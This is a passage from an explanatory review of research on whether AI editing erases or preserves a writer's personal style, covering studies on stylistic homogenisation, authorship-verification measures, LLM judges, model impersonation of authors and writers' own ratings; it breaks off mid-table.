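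Malik and Awan also tried instructing the model to preserve the author's voice. This reduced the loss on a measure based on words and runs of characters, but most of the loss on LUAR remained. Neither study shows what would happen if the editor also had samples of the author's writing or a list of habits to leave alone. None of the four studies in the first table tested a model newer than those van Nuenen used in March 2026, and later models may follow a request to preserve voice better.

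### Asking for less editing

Asking for limited corrections seems to preserve an author's voice better than asking for a rewrite in that voice. On Malik and Awan's measure based on words and character sequences, accuracy on blog posts fell by 5.0 percentage points when the instruction was to correct only grammar and spelling, and by 38.5 points when it was to rewrite for clarity and professionalism. On emails, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the first instruction, which could be due to chance, and by 28.7 points with the second.

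Even a conventional grammar corrector, which doesn't generate new text, lowered LUAR's score on the blog posts by 15 points. Some of that loss is unavoidable if the errors helped make the writers recognisable.

Uluslu and colleagues also found that heavier editing removed more traces of a writer's first language. An LLM identified the native language of learners from their English essays 88.9% of the time before editing, but only 28.7% after paraphrasing. Grammar correction left many of the traces in place because they appeared in word choice and the way writers expressed ideas, as well as in errors.

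Abdulhai and colleagues report worrying changes of meaning even from grammar edits, but most of the shift seems to come from combining the request to fix grammar with an expert's feedback on claims, evidence and reasoning. An appendix gives results for grammar edits without the feedback. On one map of meaning, the average shift was 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.033 and 0.042 with the feedback. A tool that sends a teacher's or manager's comments to the model along with a request to proofread could have the same problem.

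The study's "minimal" edits changed the mix of words by an average of 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the model, more than Claude's general revisions did. Because the instruction was to rewrite the essay, this is poor evidence that models ignore requests for light editing.

### Variety across writers

Sourati and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reported that LLMs reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21–50% in an experiment with 2,000 texts. They analysed more than 880,000 texts in total, but about 778,000 of those belong to an observational study of trends over time.

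In the experiment, three models polished or rewrote stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. The researchers gave each text a complexity score, which combined four measures of vocabulary with the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then compared how widely the scores varied before and after the models' changes.

The main results cover two instructions, one to rephrase and one to use the best syntax and grammar. Variance fell by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text, though one of these falls was only about 18%, slightly outside the published range. In another combination, the fall could have been due to chance. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected the abstracts, variance rose by 23%.

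Variance is a squared quantity, so the falls sound larger than they are. A 50% fall in variance is a 29% fall in standard deviation, and a 21% fall in variance is an 11% fall in standard deviation. Some of the vocabulary measures also depend on text length, so if the models made the texts more similar in length, that alone could have made the scores more similar.

The experiment is evidence that AI rewriting reduces variety across writers, at least with models that were already old by 2026. It doesn't show what happened to any particular writer. Someone whose writing was already of average complexity, like Ben in the invented example, could have lost nothing on this measure.

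The observational study followed Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts month by month from 2018. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, although it had already been declining in the abstracts. The share of AI-written text in earlier months helped to predict later variance in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles.

This is much weaker evidence about editing. The people posting stories in 2024 may have differed from those posting in 2018, and the detector worked best on texts that were mostly AI-written, so it may have missed lightly edited ones. The prediction for the stories also used 20 months of past values from a series of only 83, which leaves little data to test it on. The trends are consistent with AI making writing more uniform, but other changes could have produced them.

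Van Nuenen found less variety with newer models. Under the "improve" instruction, Claude reduced the variance of 45 out of 58 features, by a median of 26%, and the stories' average distance from their common centre fell by 9%. When asked to preserve the voice, Claude reduced the variance of 55 features, and the distance fell by 16%. The same request had made Claude's average shift smaller, so it seems to have moved the stories less but brought them closer together.

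One of Claude's rewrites suggests how this could happen. The narrator noticed a stranger's worrying username and wrote "I message them and ask them if they're okay". Claude, asked to preserve the voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers." If a model adds the same confessional style whenever a prompt mentions "voice", different narrators will start to sound alike. This is a guess from one example, and the other two models showed little or no such effect.

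### Matching a rewrite to its writer

Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original by finding the closest of the 300 source texts. Under the "improve" instruction, it correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance.

A shift shared by all the rewrites can produce these figures even if the authors' voices haven't disappeared. In the invented example, Editor 1 removes three uses of "but" per 1,000 words from every writer's text. Ben's new rate of 5 is then closest to Ana's old rate of 4, and Cara's new 9 is closest to Ben's old 8. Only Ana's text is matched to its source, which is no better than guessing, even though the differences between the writers are unchanged. Subtracting the average change from every rewrite before matching would show how much of the failure the shared shift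 caused. It could be a lot, since Claude's rewriting reduced the stories' average distance from their centre by only 9%, while the matching rate for its rewrites fell nearly to chance.

The program was also limited to word length and a few summaries of how varied the character runs were, so it could not use names, events or favourite phrases. A reader would easily match most of these stories. A word-based version of the program gave similar results, but it used summaries too. Because the study had only one story per author, it could not measure how well the same features would match two unassisted texts by one person. A low matching rate may therefore partly reflect weak features.

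Sourati and colleagues tested whether classifiers could still predict authors' traits, including age group, personality and political affiliation, after AI rewriting. F1 fell by only about 0.06 on average, but on some traits the classifiers lost much of their advantage over guessing. For personality, F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.602, and guessing gives 0.514, so almost 40% of the advantage disappeared. For age group, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, and guessing gives 0.244, so about 85% of the advantage disappeared.

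The classifiers were trained on unedited text, so a shift shared by all the rewritten texts could also have caused errors. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers labelled more authors as older and more Republicans as Democrats, as would be expected if all the texts had shifted in the same direction.

Another analysis avoids this problem by using correlations, which don't change if an editor adds the same amount to every text. The results were mixed. Women in the US Congress used more negative emotion words than men, and rewriting reduced the effect size of that difference from 0.25 to 0.09. But the researchers also list the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost, although the correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same.

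Traits are properties of groups, not of individual authors. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that after LLM rewriting, a classifier recognised as few as 11% of the scientific abstracts by British English writers and labelled more texts from other groups as American. A British scientist could lose every trace of British English and still be recognisable to colleagues by their frequent use of semicolons.

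Malik and Awan come closest to testing individual voice, because they compared rewrites with other texts by the same people. The table gives LUAR's accuracy at identifying the authors. A small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the heavy rewrites here.

| Type of writing | Authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
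| Workplace email | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash also lowered accuracy on the blogs, by 58.5 and 60.5 points, compared with 66.5 for Qwen, so the loss isn't limited to one small model.

The news result looks like content leakage. Each journalist covered a regular beat, so LUAR could apparently still identify them by subject after the rewriting. A program that used only function words became substantially worse at recognising them.

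Using eight rewritten messages at a time, LUAR identified about half of 20 bloggers, compared with all of them before rewriting. Adding more messages barely helped. If rewriting had only added random noise, larger samples should have cancelled it out, so the change was probably systematic. Half is still ten times the rate expected by chance, so the rewritten messages kept some of each blogger's style, subject matter or both.

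A shift shared by all authors complicates this test less than it does van Nuenen's. If everyone's emails become more formal, they sound less like the people who wrote them, and colleagues who know the old emails may notice. But accuracy only records whether a text ended up closer to another author's writing than to its own author's. It doesn't measure how far each person's writing moved or whether it left that person's normal range. Malik and Awan also had no human editor for comparison, and they call for one who makes a similar amount of change.

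## What else moves a score, and why measures disagree

Suppose an assistant edits a long email by the writer of the rota message, and the email's similarity to their earlier writing falls from 0.78 to 0.62. The score may have fallen because the assistant removed the writer's habits. It could also have fallen because the assistant corrected typing errors, made the email formal for the board, added new information, cut the text in half, or kept most of the writer's habits but added some of its own.

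### Checking the other explanations

Each of these possibilities has a fairly cheap check.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The editor corrected errors | Fix only the errors in the draft and score that version too |
| The register changed | Score the edit against the author's own writing in the new register |
| The content changed | Mask the content words in both versions and score them again |
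| The length changed | Cut the longer version to the length of the shorter one |
| The model added its own style | Have the same model edit other people's drafts, and score those edits against this author's writing |

Comparing the AI's edit with a human editor's helps separate the effects of the AI from those of the task. Say the draft scores 0.74 after someone fixes only its errors, and 0.68 after a human editor follows the same instruction as the assistant. Fixing the errors then accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.16 drop, and carrying out the rest of the instruction accounts for another 0.06. Only the last 0.06 seems to come from the AI. This division is rough because effects on a cosine similarity don't simply add up. A different editor would also have got a different score, so it is better to use several.

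The register check needs some formal writing by the same author, just as the manager's edited reports needed other reports for comparison.

Text length can change a score a great deal. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), which gives a fuller account of the blog study behind the normal ranges discussed earlier, reports an average LUAR similarity between different bloggers of 0.398 for single posts and 0.626 for groups of five posts. The bloggers were no more alike in the second comparison, but LUAR had more text to compare. A score of 0.5 between two different writers would therefore be above average for single posts and below average for groups of five.

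The same study has figures for the last check in the table, but they are for posts that a model generated from summaries, not for edits. The generated posts had an average similarity of 0.497 to the blogger they were meant to imitate and 0.459 to other bloggers. That gap of 0.038 is about 29% of the 0.130 gap between same-author and different-author human posts. The imitations were less similar to the intended blogger than other people's posts were, but they were still slightly closer to that blogger than to others. Topic may explain some of this difference, since each summary described one of the blogger's own posts.

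When an edit scores low, a large gap would suggest that the author's habits are still there beneath the model's style, while no gap would suggest that they are gone. The other people's drafts should be about similar subjects, because a difference in topic alone could produce a gap.

### Fourteen measures on the same cases

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested 14 measures on 636 cases from eight kinds of writing: short stories, song lyrics, news, business emails, scientific abstracts, blogs, food reviews and Reddit posts. Each case has a reference text and two candidates, and the measure has to pick the candidate closer to the reference in style. There are three settings:

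- **Across domains:** one candidate is by the author of the reference, and the other is by someone else doing a different kind of writing.
- **Between authors:** the candidates are by different people doing the same kind of writing.
- **Personalised or generic:** one model wrote both candidates for the same request, but it saw a sample of the author's writing for only one of them, which counts as the right answer.

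| Measure | Across domains | Between authors | Personalised or generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96% | 81% | 68% |
| o4-mini as judge | 92% | 75% | 60% |
| StyleDistance | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| Wegmann model | 91% | 67% | 56% |
| BLEU | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 16% | 26% | 42% |

BLEU was designed to grade machine translation and counts the word sequences that two texts share. Overall, it did about as well as the two style embeddings. In the last setting it was five points behind GPT-4.1, but that gap could be due to chance.

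The Llama model scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the prompt let judges answer "both" or "none", which were always wrong. When the researchers removed those options, it scored between 49% and 53%. Small judges like this one apparently couldn't do the task.

Success across domains is mostly a matter of telling a news report from a song lyric, and Jangra and colleagues treat that setting as a sanity check. They also report how far apart the two candidates' scores were, which helps to explain the fall in accuracy. Let *m* be the average amount by which the right candidate's similarity exceeds the wrong one's, and *s* the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences follow a normal curve, then:

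$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

For StyleDistance, the average difference *m* was 0.19 across domains, 0.05 between authors and 0.01 for the AI texts. The spread *s* was 0.13, 0.12 and 0.05. The formula gives accuracies of 93%, 66% and 58%, almost exactly those in the table. From the domain comparison to the AI texts, *m* shrank to about a twentieth, while *s* shrank only to about two fifths.

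The AI texts had fewer distinguishing features because both candidates carried the same model's style and answered the same request, so they also shared much of their content. The researchers read some of the personalised texts and found that the model had often failed to reproduce the author's ellipses, unusual capitals and slang.

The right answers in that setting are also uncertain, because they depend on the assumption that showing the model a sample always brought its text closer to the author's style. If it did so only 70% of the time, a perfect measure would score 70%. GPT-4.1's 68% could therefore reflect a mediocre judge, a mediocre imitator or both. Jangra and colleagues acknowledge that the generated texts may not capture the author's style.

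Comparing a draft with its edit doesn't quite match any of the three settings, but choosing between two AI edits of the same draft is close to the hardest one. These measures would therefore be at their weakest in a tool that generated five edits and kept the most "personal" one.

The texts also need to be long enough. Jangra and colleagues had several measures vote, and even the best combination was right only 54% of the time on the AI texts for Reddit, where the reference averaged 38 words. It also did poorly on business emails, which were short and similar to one another.

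### When voting helps

Suppose three measures are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

If each measure is right 70% of the time and they all make the same mistakes, a vote among them is also right 70% of the time. So voting helps most when the measures are about equally accurate and make mistakes on different texts.

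The benchmark results fit this fairly well. In the between-author setting, BLEU and ROUGE-1, which both measure shared words, differed in 22% of cases, while StyleDistance and ROUGE-1 differed in 35%. A vote combining two word-overlap measures with the two style embeddings averaged 78.0% over the three settings, compared with 73.3% for BLEU, the best single measure of the four.

Adding weaker measures to a strong one helped little. The best combination that included GPT-4.1 averaged 82.1%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4.1 alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A vote among GPT-4.1 and three other LLM judges averaged 79.3%, slightly worse than GPT-4.1 alone. These figures are optimistic because the researchers weighted each measure's vote by its accuracy on the same cases.

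Different kinds of measure can also fail on different kinds of writing. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave the Wegmann model and GPT-4o a 500-word passage with two continuations, one by the original author and one by GPT-4o, so guessing would be right half the time. The Wegmann model chose the continuation closer in style to the passage, while GPT-4o was asked which one the author had written.

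| Kind of writing | Wegmann model | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Academic articles | 55% | 73% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% |
| All six kinds | 82% | 68% |

On the podcasts, GPT-4o, as the judge, mistook its own continuation for the human one two times out of three, perhaps because a raw transcript looks less like writing than a model's tidy version. The embedding scored perfectly, which suggests that the continuations differed in some obvious surface feature, such as punctuation. Which measure looks better therefore depends on the text it is tested on, since the judge did better on fiction and the embedding did better on transcripts.

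### Three measures that barely correlate

Voting makes sense only if the measures capture the same thing, and Sawant argues that three common ones don't. For each of the 1,000 generated blog posts, the study recorded LUAR similarity, similarity in the frequencies of 60 function words, and an LLM judge's score for how many of the blogger's stylistic traits the post had. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

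| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LUAR and judge | 0.013 |
| LUAR and function words | 0.026 |
| Judge and function words | 0.067 |

Sawant concludes that the measures capture fundamentally different things. But noisy measures of the same thing can also correlate weakly if the texts hardly differ in it. Suppose two measures both record how close a text is to its author, each with its own random error. If σ is the spread of true closeness among the texts and ν the spread of each measure's error, the correlation is:

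$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

When the spread of the texts equals the spread of the errors, the correlation is 0.5. If the spread of the texts shrinks to a quarter of that and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.06. That is lower than the highest figure in the table, even though both measures still record the same thing.

That could easily have happened here. The correlations cover only posts generated by one model, with no human posts to widen the range, and the four methods' average LUAR scores differed by just 0.024. The measures were also noisy. LUAR's AUC for single human posts was 0.76, and the judge's score could take only six values because it counted five yes-or-no traits. When the judge listed traits for the same bloggers three times, the overlap between lists averaged 0.22. Two lists of five that share two traits have an overlap of 0.25, so most of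 each list changed from one run to the next.

The averages are better evidence of a real disagreement, since random errors in single posts largely cancel out over 250 posts per method.

| Compared with a blogger's real posts | LUAR | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 0.742 |
| Posts by other bloggers | 0.626 | 0.695 |
| Generated posts (range over four methods) | 0.484–0.508 | 0.741–0.761 |

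Measured by function words, even the posts generated without personalisation were as similar to the blogger's writing as the blogger's own posts were, but they were less similar when measured by LUAR.

Sawant suggests that models use function words at roughly average rates whoever they are imitating. Such text would score high on similarity. If writers are scattered evenly around an average, the squared distance between two of them is typically twice the squared distance from either one to the average, so a text with exactly average rates is typically closer to a writer than another writer's text is. An edit could also raise a draft's function-word similarity score by removing whatever made the draft unusual. Scoring the edit against other people's writing would reveal this, because a text with average rates would score well against everybody.

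### A judge that marks its own kind of work

The judge in Sawant's study disagreed with LUAR for a different reason. One of the four methods had an LLM describe a blogger's style from up to ten posts, then generated new posts from that description. The judge prepared in nearly the same way, by reading ten posts and writing five questions about the blogger's style.

| Posts judged | Share of the blogger's traits found |
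|---|---|
| Generated from a style description | 54.2% |
| The blogger's own | 42.7% |
| Other bloggers' | 39.0% |
| Generated with no personalisation | 38.4% |

The judge found more of the blogger's traits in the imitations than in the blogger's own posts. This is probably because language models pick out the same sorts of trait when they describe a style, even when, as here, they come from different companies. The imitations contained those traits because the generating model was given a description that listed them, while the real posts had them only when the blogger happened to write that way. The score therefore mostly measures how well the generating model followed instructions. LUAR scores showed no comparable advantage for this method.

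Even without the circularity, the trait score would be a poor measure of voice, because the blogger's own posts scored only 3.7 points higher than other people's. The judge did better when asked directly whether the same person could have written both a given post and one of the blogger's real posts. It accepted 30% of the blogger's own posts and 7% of other bloggers'. But it also accepted 36% of the posts from the method that used contrasting examples, again a higher rate than for the blogger's own, though this difference could be due to chance.

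An editing tool could easily make the same mistake. If it gives the editor a list of habits to keep ("uses dashes, opens with a joke") and then asks a judge to look for those habits, a caricature will get full marks. Judging the edit on habits the editor hasn't seen would be safer.

### Does LUAR only detect machine text?

LUAR was trained to tell people apart, so it might give any AI text a low score for looking unlike human writing in general, regardless of how much of one person's style the text keeps. Its low scores for generated posts may therefore understate how much of the author's style they kept.

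A finding by Zeng and Nini supports this. With LUAR and STAR, another style embedding, GPT-4o's imitations of particular people were easier to reject than ordinary writing by somebody else, although one would expect them to be harder. On business emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations than for real emails by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest that the two models may be detecting AI text, though neither was trained to. In all three of the study's collections, with every text cut to the same length, the imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the target authors' writing.

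Sawant gives three reasons to think LUAR registers more than whether a machine wrote the text. First, when LUAR compared generated posts with one another, it distinguished which blogger each was imitating, with an AUC of 0.918. Second, its similarity scores were graded, averaging 0.918 for two posts by Qwen, 0.839 for two by GLM, 0.753 for one by each, and between 0.45 and 0.49 for a generated post and a human one. Third, GLM's average score varied by up to 0.16 between generation methods, even though a machine wrote the posts in every case.

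These replies show that LUAR does more than detect machine text, but machine style may still affect the score. A detector that recognised individual models would also produce graded scores. The AUC of 0.918 may also depend partly on topic, because posts imitating the same blogger were generated from summaries of that blogger's posts. When LUAR compared generated posts with real ones, which is closer to testing an editing tool, its AUC for distinguishing the right blogger from a wrong one was only 0.632.

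A LUAR score for AI-edited text probably combines how much of the author's style remains with how much of the model's style has been added. Both losing the author's style and adding the model's can make a text sound less like its author, but they need different remedies, since restoring the writer's habits won't remove the style the model added.

### Can a model imitate a particular person?

An editor that adds an author's habits to a text has the same task as an impersonator, and studies of impersonation seem to contradict one another. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one source text in each collection in the style of many different people. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure that drew up several plans and voted on them. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one.

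Newer models did little better in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), which tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model imitated 100 Amazon reviewers from a sample of their writing, and most of the imitations did not meet a threshold based on LUAR. Models released since then may do better, and so may more determined attackers. The paper cites a study in which attacks designed to fool verification systems succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

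*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 everyday authors and got very different results for different genres. Each model received five texts by an author and a summary of a sixth, then wrote its own version of the sixth. A verification model judged whether the person who wrote the real sixth text could also have written the model's version.

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, reported near-perfect imitation of essay writers. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) found partial success with three famous novelists. In that study, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 96 short texts about a bus journey in Paris in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. A classifier trained on the novelists' real prose was then used to predict which novelist each rewrite imitated.

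| Study | Authors imitated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Nini | Private people (emails, chats, tweets) | Mostly rejected |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Consistent product reviewers | Mostly rejected |
| Wang and colleagues | Everyday authors in four genres | Accepted: news 95–97%, email 96–97%, Reddit 50–66%, blogs 17–21% |
| Jemama and Kumar | Essay writers | 91–100% accepted when the model saw two paragraphs |
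| *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* | Proust, Céline, Yourcenar | 66% matched to the right novelist (guessing: 33%; real prose: 97%) |

**Genre** explains part of the contrast, mainly because it affects how much a verification model can rely on content. In the study by Wang and colleagues, four of the models also wrote versions from the summary alone. The verification model still accepted 93–94% of the news articles and 85–86% of the emails. The writing models hadn't seen the author's style, so most of that success must come from the content or the conventions of the genre. Showing them five examples raised acceptance by about 11 percentage points for email but only two to four for news. For blogs, the examples roughly doubled the acceptance rate, but only from 8–10% to 17–21%.

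Content probably also inflated Jemama and Kumar's results. Their verification method combined runs of characters with an embedding built to compare meaning. They set its standard for "same author" by comparing the first and last 500 words of a single essay, which are bound to share a subject. Texts that a model wrote on any subject from a statistical profile of the author's style passed less than 7% of the time. One of the prompts with a sample paragraph told the models to change the subject, and 68–95% of those texts passed. However, a model can change the subject and still reuse much of the sample's vocabulary.

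Their method's error rate also depended on the kind of essay. It wrongly rejected 2.5% of same-author pairs from the academic collection used to set its standard, and 27% of those from a student forum. A tool whose normal range was based on reports could make the same error with emails.

**Fame** probably raises scores too. The prompt in the French study named the novelist and the book but included no sample, so the models relied on their training data, which presumably included a good deal of Proust and many parodies of him. They would not have seen nearly as much of a private person's work emails. The researchers also chose three novelists with sharply contrasting styles, and Proust's long sentences are easier to tell from Céline's slang than one ordinary writer's style is from another's. No study in the table imitated famous and private writers under the same conditions, so the size of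 the effect is unknown.

**The choice of measure** can reverse a result. Wang and colleagues also built a profile of each author from countable features, such as word categories and punctuation, and checked whether each generated text was closer to its target author's profile than to other authors'. They ran this check on three of the models, with a smaller set of texts.

| Genre | Accepted by the verification model | Closer to the right profile | Real texts closer to the right profile |
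|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 60% | 69% |
| Email | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Reddit | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| Blogs | 19% | 83% | 82% |

Blogs were the hardest genre to imitate according to the verification model and the easiest according to the profiles, where the imitations did as well as real posts. This may be partly because verification checks whether a text is as close to an author's writing as the author's own texts usually are, while the profile test checks only whose writing is closest. If a model adds the same features to everything it writes, its imitations will tend to fail verification, but they can pass the profile test as long as those features don't distinguish the authors from each other. The French classifier also chose the closest author, and from only three.

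Small changes to the prompt also moved the measures in opposite directions. When Wang and colleagues chose examples about as long as the text to be written, the verification model accepted slightly more texts in every genre, but the share closer to the right profile fell in all of them, by 14 points on blogs and 15 on Reddit.

In the French study, the choice of features changed whether Gemini or GPT-4o looked better at imitation. A classifier that used character runs matched 67% of Gemini's rewrites to the right novelist and 56% of GPT-4o's. With function words, the figures were 48% and 50%. Mistral came first with both sets of features, at 76% with character runs and 63% with function words.

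Some writers are also easier to imitate than others. Gupta and Ishihara found that the consistency of an author's sample was the most reliable predictor of success across models, while the author's distinctiveness compared with other reviewers did not predict it reliably. This makes sense if a model has to work out someone's habits from a few texts, because inconsistent habits are hard to spot. An editor with access to someone's old emails would presumably also do best with people who always write the same way.

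A high similarity score can also come from copying. Gupta and Ishihara found that Gemini 3 Pro, which had looked like the best imitator in their study, had copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples it was given. It did this far more often than people repeat themselves from one review to the next. An AI editor with the author's old emails in its prompt could do the same, and every copied phrase would raise the score. A tool can check for this by searching each edit for long runs of words that appear in the old emails but not in the draft.

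## How scores compare with the judgement of writers and readers

Researchers can check a similarity score by asking the writer, or the writer's friends or colleagues, whether the edited text sounds like the writer. The answers often differ from the scores, and it isn't always clear which to trust.

### Vows, apologies and 81 writers

Baumler and colleagues compared writers' ratings with LUAR scores for the same texts. They preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 100 people online. Each participant chose six personal texts to write, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. Participants wrote two of the texts alone and started the other four from an LLM's draft.

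For each task, participants listed some invented details, such as where the couple had met. In the assisted tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a short draft, and the participant spent at least two minutes editing it to reflect their own style. Participants rated how well each finished text and each unedited draft captured their style. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't finish the study or never changed a draft, which left 81 people.

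The edits varied a lot. One participant kept most of an apology to a friend but changed "behavior" to "behaviour", admitted to "causing a bit of a scene" and ended a sentence with an ellipsis. The letter's LUAR similarity to the participant's unaided writing rose by 0.20. Another participant changed only about 9% of the words in their vows, and the vows' similarity to their unaided writing fell by 0.03.

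The researchers report their results as Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* with a small correction:

$$g=J\cdot\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. If the scores follow normal curves, a *g* of 0.55 means that the average edited text was closer to its writer's style than about 71% of the unedited drafts were.

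| Measured by | Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | Similarity to the writer's unaided texts, after editing and before | +0.55 |
| LUAR | Similarity to LLM text, after editing and before | −0.41 |
| LUAR | Edited text's similarity to the writer's own unaided texts and to other participants' | +0.56 |
| LUAR | Edited text's similarity to the writer's unaided texts and to LLM text | −1.43 |
| Writers' ratings | Edited text and unedited draft | +0.56 |
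| Writers' ratings | Edited text and unaided text | +0.01 |

The edited drafts were closer to their own editor's writing than to other people's, so editing did more than make them resemble human writing in general. But −1.43 is a very large gap, and it means the text was much closer to the model's style than to the writer's. In tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance rating, the drafts had an estimated similarity of 0.51 to the writer's unaided texts and 0.73 to LLM text. Editing changed these to 0.56 and 0.69, which closed about two fifths of the gap between the two similarities.

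The edited texts were also more similar to other participants' edited texts than to the unaided writing of the participants who edited them (*g* = 1.14).

The writers, however, rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR similarity (0.24 across each person's texts), so differences in similarity account for only around 6% of the variation in ratings. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an LLM's draft, 20 chose to write alone and three chose to use the draft unedited.

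### Why the two results are hard to compare

The −1.43 and the 0.01 come from different comparisons. The LUAR analysis compared each edited text with both the writer's unaided texts and LLM text, while the ratings compared edited texts only with unaided ones. An equivalent LUAR test would check whether an edited text is as similar to a person's unaided texts as those texts are to each other. If two unaided texts by the same person typically had a similarity of 0.60, an edited text at 0.56 would be nearly normal for that person, even if it were more similar to LLM text.

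Each person also had only two unaided reference texts, written for different tasks from the edited ones, so someone's edited vows might be compared with their apology and their eulogy. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the edited texts seem further from their writers' own style than they were.

The ratings also have weaknesses. To discourage careless work, the researchers told participants that they would receive a $3 bonus only if their style was consistent throughout, though everyone eventually received it. The offer gave participants a reason to edit carefully, and perhaps also to rate the results as consistent. They also weren't sending the apology to a real friend, and someone who was might edit more and be harder to satisfy.

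The study's biggest limitation as evidence about AI editors is that participants revised a model's draft instead of checking changes to their own. They had to notice phrases they wouldn't have used. Someone checking an AI edit also has to notice what was removed, and a missing "but" may be harder to spot than an unwanted "endeavor". The finding that writers were satisfied therefore may not apply to AI editing.

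### Do writers miss things, or does the model count the wrong things?

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between ratings and scores. Writers may overlook habits the model detects, or the model may count habits that writers don't consider part of their voice.

The edits give some support to the first explanation, as participants seem to have corrected the signs of AI writing they had heard about. The words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts that participants could edit, and no more than once in all the unaided texts. Participants removed each word only twice. They removed 23% of the em dashes, which are a much better-known sign, and their edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts.

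Inexperienced readers have mistaken ideas about AI prose. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model. The participants began with wrong assumptions about how rigid and how readable AI text would be, and those who received feedback after each pair became more accurate. However, some writers do notice a change in their own work. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users of LLMs found their essays less in their own voice.

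A writer may notice a word and still leave it in place. Editing lowered the similarity to LLM text by 0.039 in tasks where participants gave style the highest importance rating, and by 0.019 in the others. Some of the model's style may therefore have remained because participants put less effort into removing it.

Some evidence also supports the second explanation. One participant's missing spaces after commas markedly affected their LUAR score, though they probably would not consider this part of their voice. The embeddings also gave conflicting results on small groups. The Wegmann model placed the LLM drafts closer to the style of 10 non-Hispanic white writers than to that of 23 Hispanic or non-white writers who wanted their race or ethnicity to come across, while LUAR gave the opposite result. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to how much editing these writers needed to do.

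Baumler takes the second explanation seriously. In the University of Maryland (UMIACS) article *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler warns researchers not to imply that a model is a better guide to what people sound like than the people themselves.

Participants may also have said "this sounds like me" partly because they liked the text. Their ratings of style had a correlation of 0.77 with their willingness to use the text, far higher than the correlation with LUAR. This could also be because people want to use text that sounds like them. But text can be well written without matching an author's voice. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a researcher describes a model that struggled to reproduce the novelist Tony Tulathimutte's style even when its prose was fluent enough for some lay readers to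 rate it highly.

Random error may also have weakened the correlation, as it may have among the three measures in Sawant's study. If it made up half the variation in each of the ratings and the LUAR scores, which is plausible for short texts and quick ratings, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true one of 0.48. But random error can't explain why the writers rated edited and unaided texts equally on average.

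### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one habit at a time. They could take a text that someone wrote alone, alter one habit that affects its LUAR score, and ask the writer which version is the original. If the writer can't tell, the researchers could point out the change and ask whether the writer wants the habit back. A writer who does had missed the change, while for one who doesn't care, the score depends on a habit they don't consider part of their voice.

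People who know the writer should take the same test. Voice, as defined here, is what makes writing recognisable as someone's, so the writer isn't the only authority on it. If colleagues can pick out the original and the writer can't, the habit is part of the writer's voice, whether or not the writer is aware of it. If nobody can, the model is probably counting something that doesn't matter to people.

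In *Comparing Human and Model Perception of Writing Style under Controlled Perturbations*, Księżniak (2026) proposes a similar experiment with about 180 people to test the hypothesis that some changes of style mislead models without affecting human judgement. In a pilot, GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased story fragments in the styles of two Polish writers, Henryk Sienkiewicz and Adam Mickiewicz. A classifier and 36 students then had to identify the style of each sentence.

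| Version | Classifier | Students |
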